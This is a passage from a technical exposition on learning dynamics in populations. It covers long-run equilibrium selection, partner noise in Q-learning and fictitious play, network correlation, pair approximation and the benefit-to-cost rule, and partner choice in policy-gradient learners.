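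When there are more than two equilibria, theorists use a result that Young applied to games in the same year. For each equilibrium, they find the set of transitions that leads there from all the others with the fewest total mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the population spends the most time at the equilibrium with the lowest total.

The equilibrium where a finite population spends most of its time may not be the one with the highest payoffs. In the stag hunt from the 2025 paper by Hu, Hu and colleagues, everyone does best if all hunt stag, but hare is the risk-dominant strategy. With ten logit agents and β = 2, all ten play hare about 500 million times as often as all ten play stag. The formula for W shows that in every symmetric two-strategy game with two attractors and random pairwise matching, logit agents spend most of their time at the attractor where most of them play the risk-dominant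 strategy, whatever the value of β.

In more complicated games, the result can depend on the type of mistake and on the order in which the limits are taken. Sandholm and Staudigl consider it more realistic in some settings for mistakes to be rarer when they reduce payoffs more, as they are under logit response. They keep the noise fixed while N grows, whereas Kandori, Mailath and Rob keep N fixed while mistakes disappear. Binmore and Samuelson argued in 1997 that the large-population limit suits most economic models better. That limit is harder to analyse, and the long-run results that Sandholm and Staudigl prove for any number of strategies cover only games with a single attracting state.

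### Do these transitions take too long to matter?

Benaïm and Weibull concede that the wait may be so long in a large population that eventual escape has little practical relevance. The stag hunt with β = 5 largely supports this. If agents review their strategies once a day, 20 hunters take about five and a half years on average to abandon hare, 50 hunters take nearly 5,000 years, and 100 take about 400 million. Long-run selection could therefore matter to a small team, but in a village the outcome depends on where play starts.

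The objection is weaker when choices are noisier. At β = 3.5, the stag hunt still has a hare attractor, but the dip that separates it from stag hunting is only 0.026 deep. A population of 100 then takes about 280 days to make the transition, instead of 400 million years. Because a modest change in β has such a large effect, we would need a quite precise estimate of β from behaviour to know whether a transition is likely within a year or practically impossible.

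Waiting times also depend on how many agents decide independently. If 1,000 people always choose in fixed groups of 50, perhaps because each group follows a leader, the population has only 20 independent decision makers. It will leave hare hunting after hundreds or a few thousand units of time, whereas 1,000 independent agents would take about 10¹⁰⁰.

The objection is stronger for agents who learn by smooth fictitious play. Benaïm and Weibull point out that fictitious play, unlike their own model, slows down over time. Chance runs of unusual play therefore move beliefs less and less, and a population that settles near one equilibrium may never leave it.

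The objection does not apply to the faster failures. A rare strategy can die out within a few revisions, and a population of a million agents leaves an unstable state within a few units of time. Noise-sustained cycles continue for as long as the population stays near the weakly stable state, so they don't require a rare event.

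## Does it matter how many partners each agent meets per round?

In a larger population, the share of agents playing each strategy fluctuates less, but each agent's experience still depends on which partners it happens to meet. A stag hunter who meets one partner per round can meet three hare hunters in a row, even in a continuum. This randomness decreases as m, the number of partners an agent meets per round, grows.

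Leung, Hu and Leung (2022), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, study the effect of m on Q-learners. In each round, every agent in a single large population chooses one action, plays it against m randomly drawn partners, and learns from the average of the m rewards. Their stag hunt has different payoffs from the earlier example:

| Own strategy | Partner plays S | Partner plays H | Mean against an even mix | Variance against an even mix |
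|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If a share q of the population plays S, S earns 3q on average and H earns 1 + q, so S earns more when more than half the population plays it. At exactly half, the two strategies have the same average reward, but the reward from S is always 1.5 away from its mean and the reward from H only 0.5 away, so the variances are 2.25 and 0.25.

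Suppose an agent with learning rate α = 0.1 always plays S while the population stays evenly mixed. After each round, its estimate Q of the reward from S becomes 0.9Q + 0.1r, where r is the average reward from that round's partners.

1. The m partners are independent draws, so r has variance 2.25/m.
2. If Q has variance V before the round, it has variance 0.81V + 0.01 × 2.25/m afterwards.
3. In the long run the two are equal, so 0.19V = 0.0225/m and V ≈ 0.118/m.
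4. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.34 when m = 1 and 0.11 when m = 10.

For any learning rate α and reward variance σ², the same steps give V = ασ²/((2 − α)m), which does not depend on the population size N. With α = 0.1, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average over the last 19 rounds, or 19 meetings when m = 1. An agent who always plays H has a much steadier estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.11 at m = 1.

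### A predictable density of unlucky agents

In a continuum, individual luck produces a spread of estimates across agents. If a million agents always play S with m = 1, roughly two thirds of them hold an estimate within 0.34 of the true value, 1.5, at any time. Nobody can predict which agents will overestimate it later, but the proportions barely change, and the average estimate typically differs from 1.5 by only about 0.0003. The density of estimates is therefore still deterministic.

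A continuity equation can't describe this density, because agents with the same estimate meet different partners and separate, which breaks the equal-rewards condition of Hu, Leung and colleagues. The Fokker–Planck equation adds a term for the separation. For agents who always play S, it is

∂p/∂t = −∂(vp)/∂Q + ½ ∂²(Dp)/∂Q²,

where v = α(u − Q) is the speed at which an estimate moves towards the expected reward u, and D = α²σ²/m is the variance that one round adds. The first term narrows the density and the second widens it. They balance when the variance is ασ²/(2m), which gives a standard deviation of 0.335 at m = 1. The exact figure is 0.344, and the difference comes from replacing rounds with continuous time. As m grows, D goes to zero and the continuity equation returns.

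Leung and colleagues include the factor ½ when they define the spreading term but omit it from their final equation. Omitting it would double the variance and raise the standard deviation at m = 1 from 0.34 to about 0.47. The close fit to their simulations suggests that the error is only in the printed formula.

### Two models of Q-learning

Leung and colleagues set out to correct the model in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019), which treats each agent as if it played against one fictitious partner who uses the population's average strategy. The model consists of three coupled equations: one for how fast an agent's estimates change, a continuity equation for the density of estimates across the population, and one for average play.

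The fictitious partner gives exactly the right expected reward for any number of partners m, because pairwise payoffs are linear in the partner's play. Only the variance of the reward depends on m, and the model sets it to zero. The paper, however, justifies the fictitious partner as an approximation to expected rewards that improves as m grows.

Its simulations could hardly have revealed the problem, because each agent met either 50 partners per round or all 999 others. They used 1,000 agents, 100 runs per setting and α = 0.1. The results with 50 and 999 partners matched each other and the model. In the simulated stag hunt, which has the payoffs of the earlier example, the estimate of S against an even mix would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 at m = 1 but only 0.065 at m = 50. Hu and colleagues reasonably concluded that the model works when both m and N are large enough.

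Leung and colleagues keep the same expected change in each estimate and add the variances. A real Q-learner does not always play S, and it updates an estimate only after using the corresponding action. If it plays s with probability xₛ, the variance of one round's change in Qₛ is

α²xₛ(1 − xₛ)(uₛ − Qₛ)² + α²xₛσₛ²/m.

The second term is partner noise. The first term comes from the agent's own random choice, because the estimate changes only if the agent plays s. The first term does not contain m, so it remains even if every agent meets the whole population in every round.

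If agents start with both estimates at zero in an evenly mixed population, the choice term for Q_S is 0.0056 and the partner term is 0.0113/m. Partner noise is twice as large as choice noise at m = 1, equal to it at m = 2, and a fifth of it at m = 10. With infinitely many partners, half the agents raise their estimate of S to 0.15 after the first round, and the other half raise their estimate of H to 0.15. The fictitious-partner model instead moves both estimates to 0.075 for every agent, a combination no agent actually holds. Changes in the two estimates are negatively correlated across agents because each agent updates only one estimate per round.

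Choice noise fades if rewards settle, because the factor uₛ − Qₛ goes to zero as the estimate becomes accurate. It therefore matters mostly while agents are still learning or if the population never settles. Partner noise continues as long as partners differ.

Leung and colleagues tested their equation on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, hawk–dove and rock–paper–scissors. They simulated 2,000 agents, averaged 100 runs for each setting, and used α = 0.1 and β = 2 by default. Agents began with all estimates at zero, or with the first action's estimate at 1 and the others at zero. For m = 1 and m = 2, the new equation followed the average estimates more closely than the 2019 model in every comparison they show. In the stag hunt and hawk–dove, the 2019 model settled at clearly wrong values. The new equation was also more accurate when each agent met everyone else, where only choice noise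 remains. Like the earlier tests of the continuity equation, these comparisons cover only averages.

### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Optimistic and pessimistic Q-learners don't cancel out, which makes partner noise matter more. An agent that has had bad luck with S plays it less often and so is slow to learn that its estimate is too low, while an agent that has had good luck keeps playing S and soon corrects its estimate.

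We can calculate the long-run effect when a fixed share of the population plays S:

1. Consider only the rounds in which the agent plays S. Its estimate of S changes only then, so over those rounds the estimate has mean u_S and variance V_S, however long the gaps between them.
2. The average gap is one divided by the probability of playing S. Under logit response this is 1 + exp(−β(Q_S − Q_H)) rounds, which grows quickly as Q_S falls.
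3. Low estimates therefore last longer. If estimates are roughly normally distributed, averaging the exponential over them multiplies it by exp(½β²V_S).
4. The same argument for H gives the odds of playing S rather than H as

exp(β[(u_S − ½βV_S) − (u_H − ½βV_H)]).

In the long run, Q-learners thus behave like logit agents who subtract ½βV from each strategy's payoff. The population avoids the strategy with the more variable reward, even though the learning rule includes no risk aversion.

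With β = 2, m = 1 and an even mix, the deduction is about 0.12 for S and 0.01 for H, so agents play S about 45% of the time instead of 50%. That makes stag hunting less rewarding for everyone, which lowers the share of S further. The table gives the shares at which this process stops changing for α = 0.1.

| Partners per round (m) | Long-run share playing S |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 35% |
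| 100 | 43% |
| No partner noise | 50% |

The effect is this large because β = 2 is the critical value for this game, as it was for the pure coordination game, so the population has almost no tendency to return to an even split after a small push. At β = 1, meeting one partner per round lowers the share of stag hunters only from 50% to 47%. At β = 3, the population has a mostly-hare and a mostly-stag attractor, and partner noise at m = 1 moves the unstable state between them from 50% to roughly 75% stag hunters. A population that would settle on stag with many partners can therefore settle on hare with one.

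Leung and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on m, but in the opposite direction. They report that populations starting with all estimates at zero settle with fewer stag hunters as m increases, and reach the even split only as m goes to infinity. This limit agrees with the calculation, but a decline towards it is hard to reconcile with the learning rule, because it would require a majority of stag hunters at finite m. At β = 2, no steady state with a finite m can have such a majority, since the deduction for S always exceeds the one for H. Either those runs used other settings or the description reverses the direction. Leung and colleagues report similar effects of m in hawk–dove.

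### Trading partners for patience

The variance depends on α and m almost entirely through the ratio α/m. An agent with α = 0.01 who meets one partner per round has an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.106, nearly the same as the 0.109 of an agent with α = 0.1 who meets ten. The first agent takes 69 rounds to correct half of an error, while the second takes about 7, so both have met nearly 70 partners by then. Meeting more partners per round lets agents gather the same amount of evidence in fewer rounds.

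At the other extreme, α = 1 means that agents remember only the last round. In an example from Fudenberg and Takahashi, agents prefer to do the opposite of their partner and always play the best reply to what they last observed. If agents observe everyone's play, the population swings between all A and all B from any uneven start. If they observe only their own partner, a population with k agents playing A has k agents playing B in the next round, and then k playing A again. A population that starts with 60% playing A would therefore alternate between 60% and 40% forever, however large it is.

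Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, show that a higher learning rate can also change where a population ends up. Their agents adjust the probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and pairs stay together only after both have cooperated. In the noise-free equation for two-round episodes, cooperation grows only if the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities is above about 0.07, for the payoffs used in the simulations. A population in which everyone starts at 0.5 has no variance, so it should drift towards defection. It stays close to that prediction at low learning rates, but at higher ones chance events spread the agents out and some of them form a cooperating cluster. The paper's Fokker–Planck equation reproduces the simulated densities well at a learning rate of α = 0.01, but Russell and colleagues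 note that it becomes less accurate as α rises, because it replaces each jump in an agent's cooperation probability with many small steps.

### Fictitious play from private observations

With public observations, the variance of beliefs in smooth fictitious play falls as 1/t². If agents see only their own partners, new disagreement appears in every round. Let λ be the weight of an agent's initial belief, measured in observations, and let the population stay at a share q of stag hunters. After t rounds, the differences in luck contribute

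t q(1 − q) / (m(λ + t)²)

to the variance of beliefs, which is close to q(1 − q)/(mt) for large t. This falls more slowly than 1/t², so private luck eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement. Even a population that starts in perfect agreement first becomes divided. With λ = 10, q = 0.5 and m = 1, the standard deviation of beliefs rises to 0.08 after ten rounds before it declines.

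The next table compares these agents with Q-learners with α = 0.1 who always play S. It gives the standard deviation of the reward that agents expect from S in the 2022 stag hunt when every agent starts with the correct value of 1.5.

| Rounds | Q-learning, m = 1 | Q-learning, m = 10 | Fictitious play, m = 1 | Fictitious play, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
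| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

A fictitious player also learns about its partners whichever action it takes, so it has no choice noise. A pessimist therefore gets as much new evidence as an optimist, and the bias against risky strategies doesn't arise in this way.

Fudenberg and Takahashi's result that private observers still come to agree depends on updates that shrink over time. After n rounds, each update is about 1/n in size, and the squares of these sizes have a finite sum, so the remaining noise goes to zero. Their simulations show that private observation can still affect the path. In a pure coordination game, a minority with firm initial beliefs could win over a majority with weak ones, and this effect was stronger when agents saw only their own matches.

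The noise in fictitious play disappears because agents weight old and new observations equally, so it no longer disappears if agents forget. *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) compares fictitious play with and without forgetting. In the model, two random agents play at a time, each sees only the other's action, and the remaining agents learn nothing. Agents play exact best replies, and each observation adds a small amount h to the agent's count for the observed action. With a memory factor μ, an agent also discards a fraction μh of its old counts at each update.

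To leading order in h, the density of counts follows a continuity equation, even though every observation is private, because when h is small an agent needs many meetings before its beliefs change much, and its luck averages out. The next approximation adds a spreading term proportional to h. (The printed equation omits the factor ½ here too.) Without forgetting, counts grow without limit and the noise in beliefs vanishes, but with forgetting, beliefs keep fluctuating around the equilibrium. Perepelitsa describes the deviations as of order h, but their variance is proportional to h, so reducing h a hundredfold makes the typical deviation only ten times smaller.

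Perepelitsa's numerical test used 1,000 agents, h = 0.001 and no forgetting, in a game that rewards partners for choosing different actions. The initial counts filled a square with sides of length 1. The leading-order equation predicted that the square would move without changing shape, and the simulation agreed well with this prediction. By the model's time scale, each agent updates about 20,000 times during the test, although the text and the figure caption imply fewer updates and disagree with each other. At that h, chance moves an agent's counts by only about 0.07 along each axis. The test therefore supports the equation when noise is small, but is little evidence about agents who learn from a handful of meetings.

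In a companion paper, *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019), Perepelitsa applies the method to agents who keep a running total of the reward from each action and choose actions in proportion to these totals. In simulations of 100 agents playing a game with a dominant strategy, the time until 90% of the agents played that strategy with probability at least 0.9 was roughly proportional to 1/μ. Perepelitsa infers that natural selection should favour short memories. The equation behind this inference omits the spreading term, so it includes the faster learning that comes with a short memory but not the extra noise.

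Both derivations assume that the states of two randomly chosen agents are independent. Independence is plausible when the same pair rarely meets, but Perepelitsa does not prove it, and assuming it rules out any coordination between agents. The companion paper also warns that the equation and the original random process may behave differently in the long run.

### When the number of partners makes no difference

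Some populations follow the same equation regardless of m, the number of partners each agent meets per round. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miękisz (2018) consider agents who compare their average payoff from a few random partners with another agent's, and copy that agent at a rate linear in the payoff difference. Expected switching then depends only on expected payoffs, so an infinite population follows the replicator equation even though having few partners makes payoffs more variable.

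Pairwise proportional imitation has the same property. In an evenly mixed population playing the 2022 stag hunt, agents who knew the exact average payoffs would never switch. With m = 1, a stag hunter who has just earned 3 attracts imitators, and one who has just earned 0 looks for someone to copy. Agents switch often, but the shares stay constant because equal numbers switch each way.

The answer depends on whether the learning rule is linear in payoffs. Suppose agents use a nonlinear rule, copying whoever earned more in the last round, and 40% of the population hunts stag in the earlier example, where S earns 4 or 0 and H earns 2 or 1. On average S earns 1.6 and H earns 1.4, so with many partners stag hunting spreads. With one partner each, a stag hunter out-earns a hare hunter only if it met another stag hunter, which happens 40% of the time, so stag hunting declines. Meeting one partner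 instead of many moves the turning point from a third of the population to a half. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that random payoffs lower the effective intensity of selection, meaning that payoff differences have less influence on who gets copied. In this example, the randomness also reverses the direction of change.

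The result for linear imitation also requires that an agent and the one it might copy do not play each other. Hauert and Miękisz show that if the two always play each other, and only their other partners are random, the outcome depends on how many partners each agent has. By their formula, the turning point in the 2022 stag hunt rises from 50% stag hunters to 60% when each agent has eleven partners and to 83% when it has four. With three or fewer, hare hunting always wins.

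If an agent's only partner is its competitor, only two entries of the payoff matrix matter, those for what each strategy earns against the other. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) finds the same dependence when a population updates after every game. In one of its examples, cooperation is the better choice against every partner. A cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator and 0.25 from a defector, while a defector earns 0.75 from a cooperator and 0.01 from another defector. But when a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 0.75 and the cooperator 0.25, so selection after every game favours defection, although the replicator equation for the same payoffs leads to full cooperation. The discrepancy disappears as the number of games between updates grows.

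## What changes when partners are not drawn at random?

In a randomly matched population, stag hunters and hare hunters are equally likely to meet a stag hunter. On a fixed network, or when agents can choose which partners to keep, stag hunters may mostly meet each other. The population shares then no longer determine what each strategy earns.

Let q(S|S) be the chance that a stag hunter's partner hunts stag, and q(S|H) the chance that a hare hunter's partner does. With the payoffs of the original stag hunt, S earns 4q(S|S) and H earns 1 + q(S|H). Random matching makes both chances equal to the share x of stag hunters, so at x = 0.3 S earns 1.2 and H earns 1.3. If 10% of each agent's meetings are instead with someone sure to play the same strategy, and the rest are random, then q(S|S) is 0.37 and q(S|H) is 0.27, so S earns 1.48 and H earns 1.27. This correlation lowers the turning point,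 the share of stag hunters above which S earns more than H, from a third to 22%.

### Many fixed neighbours or few

On a fixed network, correlation arises because neighbours keep responding to each other. Its strength depends on how many neighbours influence each agent. The table shows this with long-run values for a very large population of logit agents with β = 1. The agents review their strategies one at a time and judge each strategy by its average payoff against their neighbours' current play. Agents with two neighbours form a ring, and agents with ten form a random network.

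| Neighbours per agent | Share hunting stag | q(S\|S) | q(S\|H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 88% | 27% |
| 2 | 74% | 82% | 50% |
| 10 | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Fewer agents hunt stag in the top rows mainly because of the noise from having few partners, rather than because of correlation. Agents who looked at one fresh random partner before each review would also hunt stag 69% of the time. But two such agents would play the same strategy in only 57% of random meetings, compared with 83% in fixed pairs. Adding more pairs to the population doesn't change these percentages.

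### When dense networks recover the mean dynamic

*Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* (Keliger and Horváth, 2022) proves that a large number of neighbours can replace random matching. The theorem covers many rules under which agents respond to the average behaviour of their neighbours, including copying a random neighbour and a version of logit response.

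They start with one equation per agent, for the probability that the agent plays each strategy. Two strategies and N agents then require N equations. The approximation keeps the network but treats neighbours' choices as independent. If every agent has k neighbours, the expected error in the population shares over a fixed time is at most

C(1/√k + 1/√N),

where C depends on the length of time and the revision rule, but not on N or k. The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one:

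1. In the imaginary population, each agent responds to its neighbours' predicted probabilities instead of their actual choices. Its agents therefore remain independent if they start out independent.
2. Both populations use the same random draws, so an agent behaves differently in them only when its neighbours' actual choices differ from the prediction.
3. The average of k independent neighbours typically differs from its prediction by about 1/√k. These differences can grow over time, but only by a bounded factor over a fixed period.
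4. Averaging over the whole imaginary population adds an error of about 1/√N.

If all agents also start with the same probabilities, the N equations have identical solutions and each reduces to the ordinary mean dynamic, so the rest of the network's structure doesn't matter. Keliger and Horváth illustrate the role of k with an epidemic on a ring of 1,000 agents. The approximation was more accurate when agents were linked to their 100 nearest neighbours than when they were linked to only ten.

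Suppose the condition on starting probabilities does not hold. For example, a million agents stand on a ring, each linked to the nearest 100, and all the stag hunters occupy one continuous stretch containing 30% of the population. Nearly every stag hunter then meets only stag hunters and earns 4, not the 1.2 that random matching predicts. The equations for individual agents can describe this population, but a single equation for its average cannot.

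*Interacting stochastic processes on sparse random graphs*, a survey by Ramanan (2024), describes what happens when each pair of agents is linked independently with the same probability. If the average number of links per agent grows without limit as the population grows, a class of random processes on the network has the same limit as when everyone interacts with everyone. Each agent's influence on any other vanishes, so agents become nearly independent.

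If the average number of links per agent stays bounded, neighbours remain correlated however large the population becomes, and the shape of the network still matters. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2015), for example, places agents on a grid. In games where each strategy can invade a population playing the other, the replicator equation predicts that both survive. On the grid, both survive in some of these games if agents interact over a long enough range, but a shorter range reduces the set of payoffs that allow coexistence.

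### Pair approximation

On a sparse network, the equations must include the correlation between neighbours' strategies. Pair approximation does this by tracking the share of each type of linked pair as well as the share of each strategy. With two strategies, C and D, the only extra variable needed is q(C|C), the probability that a neighbour of a C-player also plays C. The other conditional probabilities follow from q(C|C) and the share p of C-players, because the number of links from C-players to D-players must equal the number from D-players to C-players. The method assumes that an agent's neighbours are independent of each other given the agent's own strategy.

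Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, applied pair approximation to a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b, at a cost c to itself per neighbour. A defector provides no benefit and bears no cost. Under random matching, defectors always earn more, so the replicator equation leads to universal defection.

The main model uses death–birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. A neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff, where payoff is the total from its games with all its neighbours. We can also read the rule as an agent forgetting its strategy and copying a neighbour. Selection is weak, meaning that w is close to zero and payoffs only slightly affect who wins.

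With k neighbours per agent, the calculation runs as follows:

1. When a cooperator replaces a defector, the newcomer has one certain cooperating neighbour, its parent. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D), so the number of links between cooperators rises by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average.
2. When a defector replaces a cooperator, the parent is a defector, and the number of links between cooperators falls by (k − 1)q(C|C) on average.
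3. Since selection is weak, these two kinds of replacement are almost equally common. The number of such links therefore settles when

q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

4. Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector has, on average. This is worth b.
5. The cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its payoff advantage is therefore b − ck.

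Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k.

"Favoured" means that a single cooperator's strategy is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a strategy with no advantage, whose chance is 1/N.

For example, let k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, and suppose half of the population cooperates. A cooperator's neighbour then cooperates with probability 2/3, and a defector's with probability 1/3. The empty place contributes equally to both competitors, so it can be left out of the comparison. The cooperator receives 10 and loses 4, while the defector receives 5, which puts the cooperator ahead by 1.

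Competition between nearby agents also affects the result. With b = 3.5, cooperators in this population earn about 0.67 more than defectors on average, yet selection still favours defection because b is below the threshold of 4. The defectors who compete for empty places live near cooperators and receive more help than the average defector. The model must therefore describe whom agents compete with or copy, as well as replacing population shares with conditional probabilities in the payoff formula.

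### A replicator equation with different payoffs

Weak selection has another role in this derivation. Correlations between neighbours change through ordinary replacements, whereas the share of cooperators changes systematically only through small differences in fitness. The correlations therefore settle while the share has barely moved, and we can write them as a function of the share. If each agent dies once per unit of time on average, the result for k ≥ 3 is

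dp/dt = w × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × p(1 − p)(b − ck).

This is a replicator equation, but its payoff advantage is b − ck. With k fresh random partners, the advantage would be −ck.

The same correction applies to other games. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) gives it as an addition to the payoff that strategy i earns against strategy j. For death–birth updating, the addition is

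[(k + 1)aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − (k + 1)aⱼⱼ] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)],

where aᵢⱼ is the original payoff. In the stag hunt with ten neighbours, this lowers the turning point from a third of the population to 22%. With five neighbours it is only 4%, and with four or three, stag hunting spreads from any positive share. With 100 neighbours, the turning point is back up to 32%.

Even when the corrected equation is right on average, noise can obscure the changes it predicts. Over a time of about 1/w, selection can change the shares substantially, while random replacements move them by roughly 1/√(wN), which is small when w is much larger than 1/N. In *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Chen (2020) proves convergence to a replicator equation on suitable networks when w satisfies this condition and is also much smaller than 1. A population of one million with w = 0.01 meets both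 conditions, and its noise is of order 0.01. When w is of order 1/N, random drift matters as much as selection, and the limit is a random process.

### How well the benefit-to-cost rule holds

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on rings, grids, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many links. They used populations of 100 and 500, with w = 0.01 and an average of two to ten neighbours per agent, and estimated each probability of takeover from a million runs. The results agreed well with the rule, especially in the larger populations. The fit was worse when agents had many neighbours on average and the number varied between agents.

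In these simulations, a ratio above k was necessary but not always sufficient. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) derives a condition that includes population size. When every agent has k equally important neighbours, it becomes

b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2).

With ten neighbours, b/c must exceed 12.25 in a population of 100 and about 10.4 in a population of 500. If each agent is linked to at least half the population, no ratio is high enough. This fits the earlier result that dense networks behave like random matching.

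Pair approximation also ignores short loops, such as those formed when two of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Grids have many short loops, so the method's success there needed another explanation. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proves that, under weak selection, the rule holds on every sufficiently large network where all agents have k neighbours. In *Wright-Fisher diffusions for evolutionary games with death-birth updating*, Chen (2017) notes that it is unclear how to verify pair approximation's independence assumptions. Chen's proof avoids these assumptions by comparing the game with a model in which agents copy neighbours regardless of payoff.

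The rule for the prisoner's dilemma is therefore better supported than the method first used to derive it. For games with more than two players, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, found that pair approximation agreed with simulations on rings and random regular networks, but also found systematic differences.

The condition b/c > k depends on the update rule even when selection is weak. Ohtsuki and colleagues compared three rules that behave almost identically in a well-mixed population:

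| Update rule | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|
| Death–birth: a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to replace it | b/c > k |
| Imitation: a random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth–death: an agent reproduces in proportion to fitness and replaces a random neighbour | Never |

Under birth–death updating, the outcome depends on competition between cooperators and defectors who are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help on average, but only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. This makes b/c > k a poor general rule for learners on networks, because it requires agents who copy their neighbours in a particular way and respond weakly to payoffs. Agents who play a best reply would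 always defect.

### Why population network games are an intermediate case

A population network game fixes which populations interact but draws individual partners at random. Suppose population A plays the stag hunt only with B, and C plays only with D. Everyone in A and B hunts stag, and everyone in C and D hunts hare. Half of all agents then hunt stag, but every agent meets only partners who make the same choice.

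One equation for the combined population would give S a payoff of 2 and H a payoff of 1.5, and would wrongly predict that exact maximisers in C and D switch to stag. Separate equations for the four populations give the right payoffs because the correlation disappears once we know which population an agent belongs to. These equations work even though each population has only one neighbour, because each agent still draws its partners from an entire population.

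The equations need more justification if agents draw their partners once and keep them. Dionigi and Keliger (2025) study this case in *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations*. They divide agents into a fixed number of large groups, with a link probability for each pair of groups, and use one set of equations per group. Over a fixed time, the typical error is at most of order 1/√k, where k is now the average number of links per agent. If agents in the same group start with nearly the same probabilities, the error is at most of order 1/k or 1/√N, whichever is larger. Both results assume that k grows at least as fast as some positive power of N.

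For a million agents with 100 links each, 1/√N is 0.001, 1/k is 0.01 and 1/√k is 0.1. These figures leave out unknown constants, but they suggest that adding links would reduce the error more than adding agents. The largest errors require a starting state that depends on the network. For example, suppose the better-connected half of the agents hunt stag. In a random network with an average of 100 links per agent, those agents have about 108 each, so about 54% of all links lead to a stag hunter, although only 50% of agents hunt stag.

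If each agent instead keeps a single partner from each neighbouring population, the usual equations remain unreliable however large the populations are. In the two-population stag hunt, the result is the same as for the fixed pairs in the first table.

### Learners who choose whether to keep a partner

Agents can also create correlation by leaving some partners and staying with others. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) compares gradient learners in stable pairs with learners who meet briefly in a large population. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, selfish learners in a stable pair typically fail to reach the best outcome for the pair. Brief encounters can reverse the direction of learning, and a large population can reach the best payoffs if agents have some choice of partner.

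Russell, Leung and Turrini derive a population equation for learners who keep a partner only after both have cooperated. Otherwise, they draw a new partner for the next round. Each learner uses policy gradient to adjust its probability of cooperating after an episode of several rounds. Cooperating gives the partner a payoff of b, while defecting gives the agent itself c.

With two rounds per episode, we can calculate the incentive to cooperate from the mean μ and variance V of the agents' cooperation probabilities:

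1. An agent who defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average.
2. An agent who cooperates keeps a partner with cooperation probability y if that partner also cooperates, which happens with probability y. Otherwise it draws a new partner.
3. Its next partner therefore cooperates with average probability E[y² + (1 − y)μ] = μ + V.
4. Cooperating in the first round thus brings an expected gain of bV in the second. Cooperating costs c in each round, and in the last round it brings no later gain.

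The noise-free equation increases every agent's probability of cooperating when

bV > 2c.

For example, let b = 3 and c = 0.1, and suppose half of the agents cooperate with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9. The variance is 0.16, so first-round cooperation raises the next partner's average probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.66. This increase is worth 0.48, well above the combined cost of 0.2. If all agents cooperated with the same probability, a retained partner would be no better than a new one.

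For episodes of n rounds, the paper's proof gives the sufficient condition bV > cn/(n − 1). The variance V of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4, so two-round episodes can meet this condition only if b > 8c. If b is just above 4c, only very long episodes can meet it.

Keeping the same partner does not by itself lead to cooperation. If pairs always stay together for the whole episode, or always separate, an agent's action has no effect on whom it meets next, and the population learns to defect. But cooperation can grow even when pairs stay together only after both defect, because defectors then tend to stay paired with other defectors.

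When cooperation grows under the noise-free equation, it stops short of full cooperation. As agents become more cooperative, their probabilities of cooperating eventually become more alike, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Growth stops when the variance of these probabilities has fallen to 2c/b, about 0.067 for the payoffs above.

Chance events can supply variance that the population lacks at the start. The main simulations of 1,000 agents began with a variance of 0.05, below the threshold, yet a cooperating cluster and a defecting cluster emerged.

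A mean-field model that includes this noise still works here because the correlation between partners follows from the current distribution of cooperation probabilities. New pairs form at random at the start of each episode, and agents do not change their probabilities until it ends, so the model can calculate whom each type of agent meets in later rounds without recording individual partnerships. If pairs stayed together across many episodes, partners would learn from each other's changing behaviour, and their probabilities would become correlated. Two populations could then have the same distribution of probabilities but different pairings, so a model would have to track the distribution of pairs.

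## How large must a population be in practice?

A population equation can describe a group of eight people fairly well, but several thousand simulated language-model agents can be too few. The size needed depends on how agents meet and change strategy, and on how close the population starts to the boundary between two outcomes, so a figure measured in one setting rarely applies to another.

### Rock–paper–scissors in groups of eight

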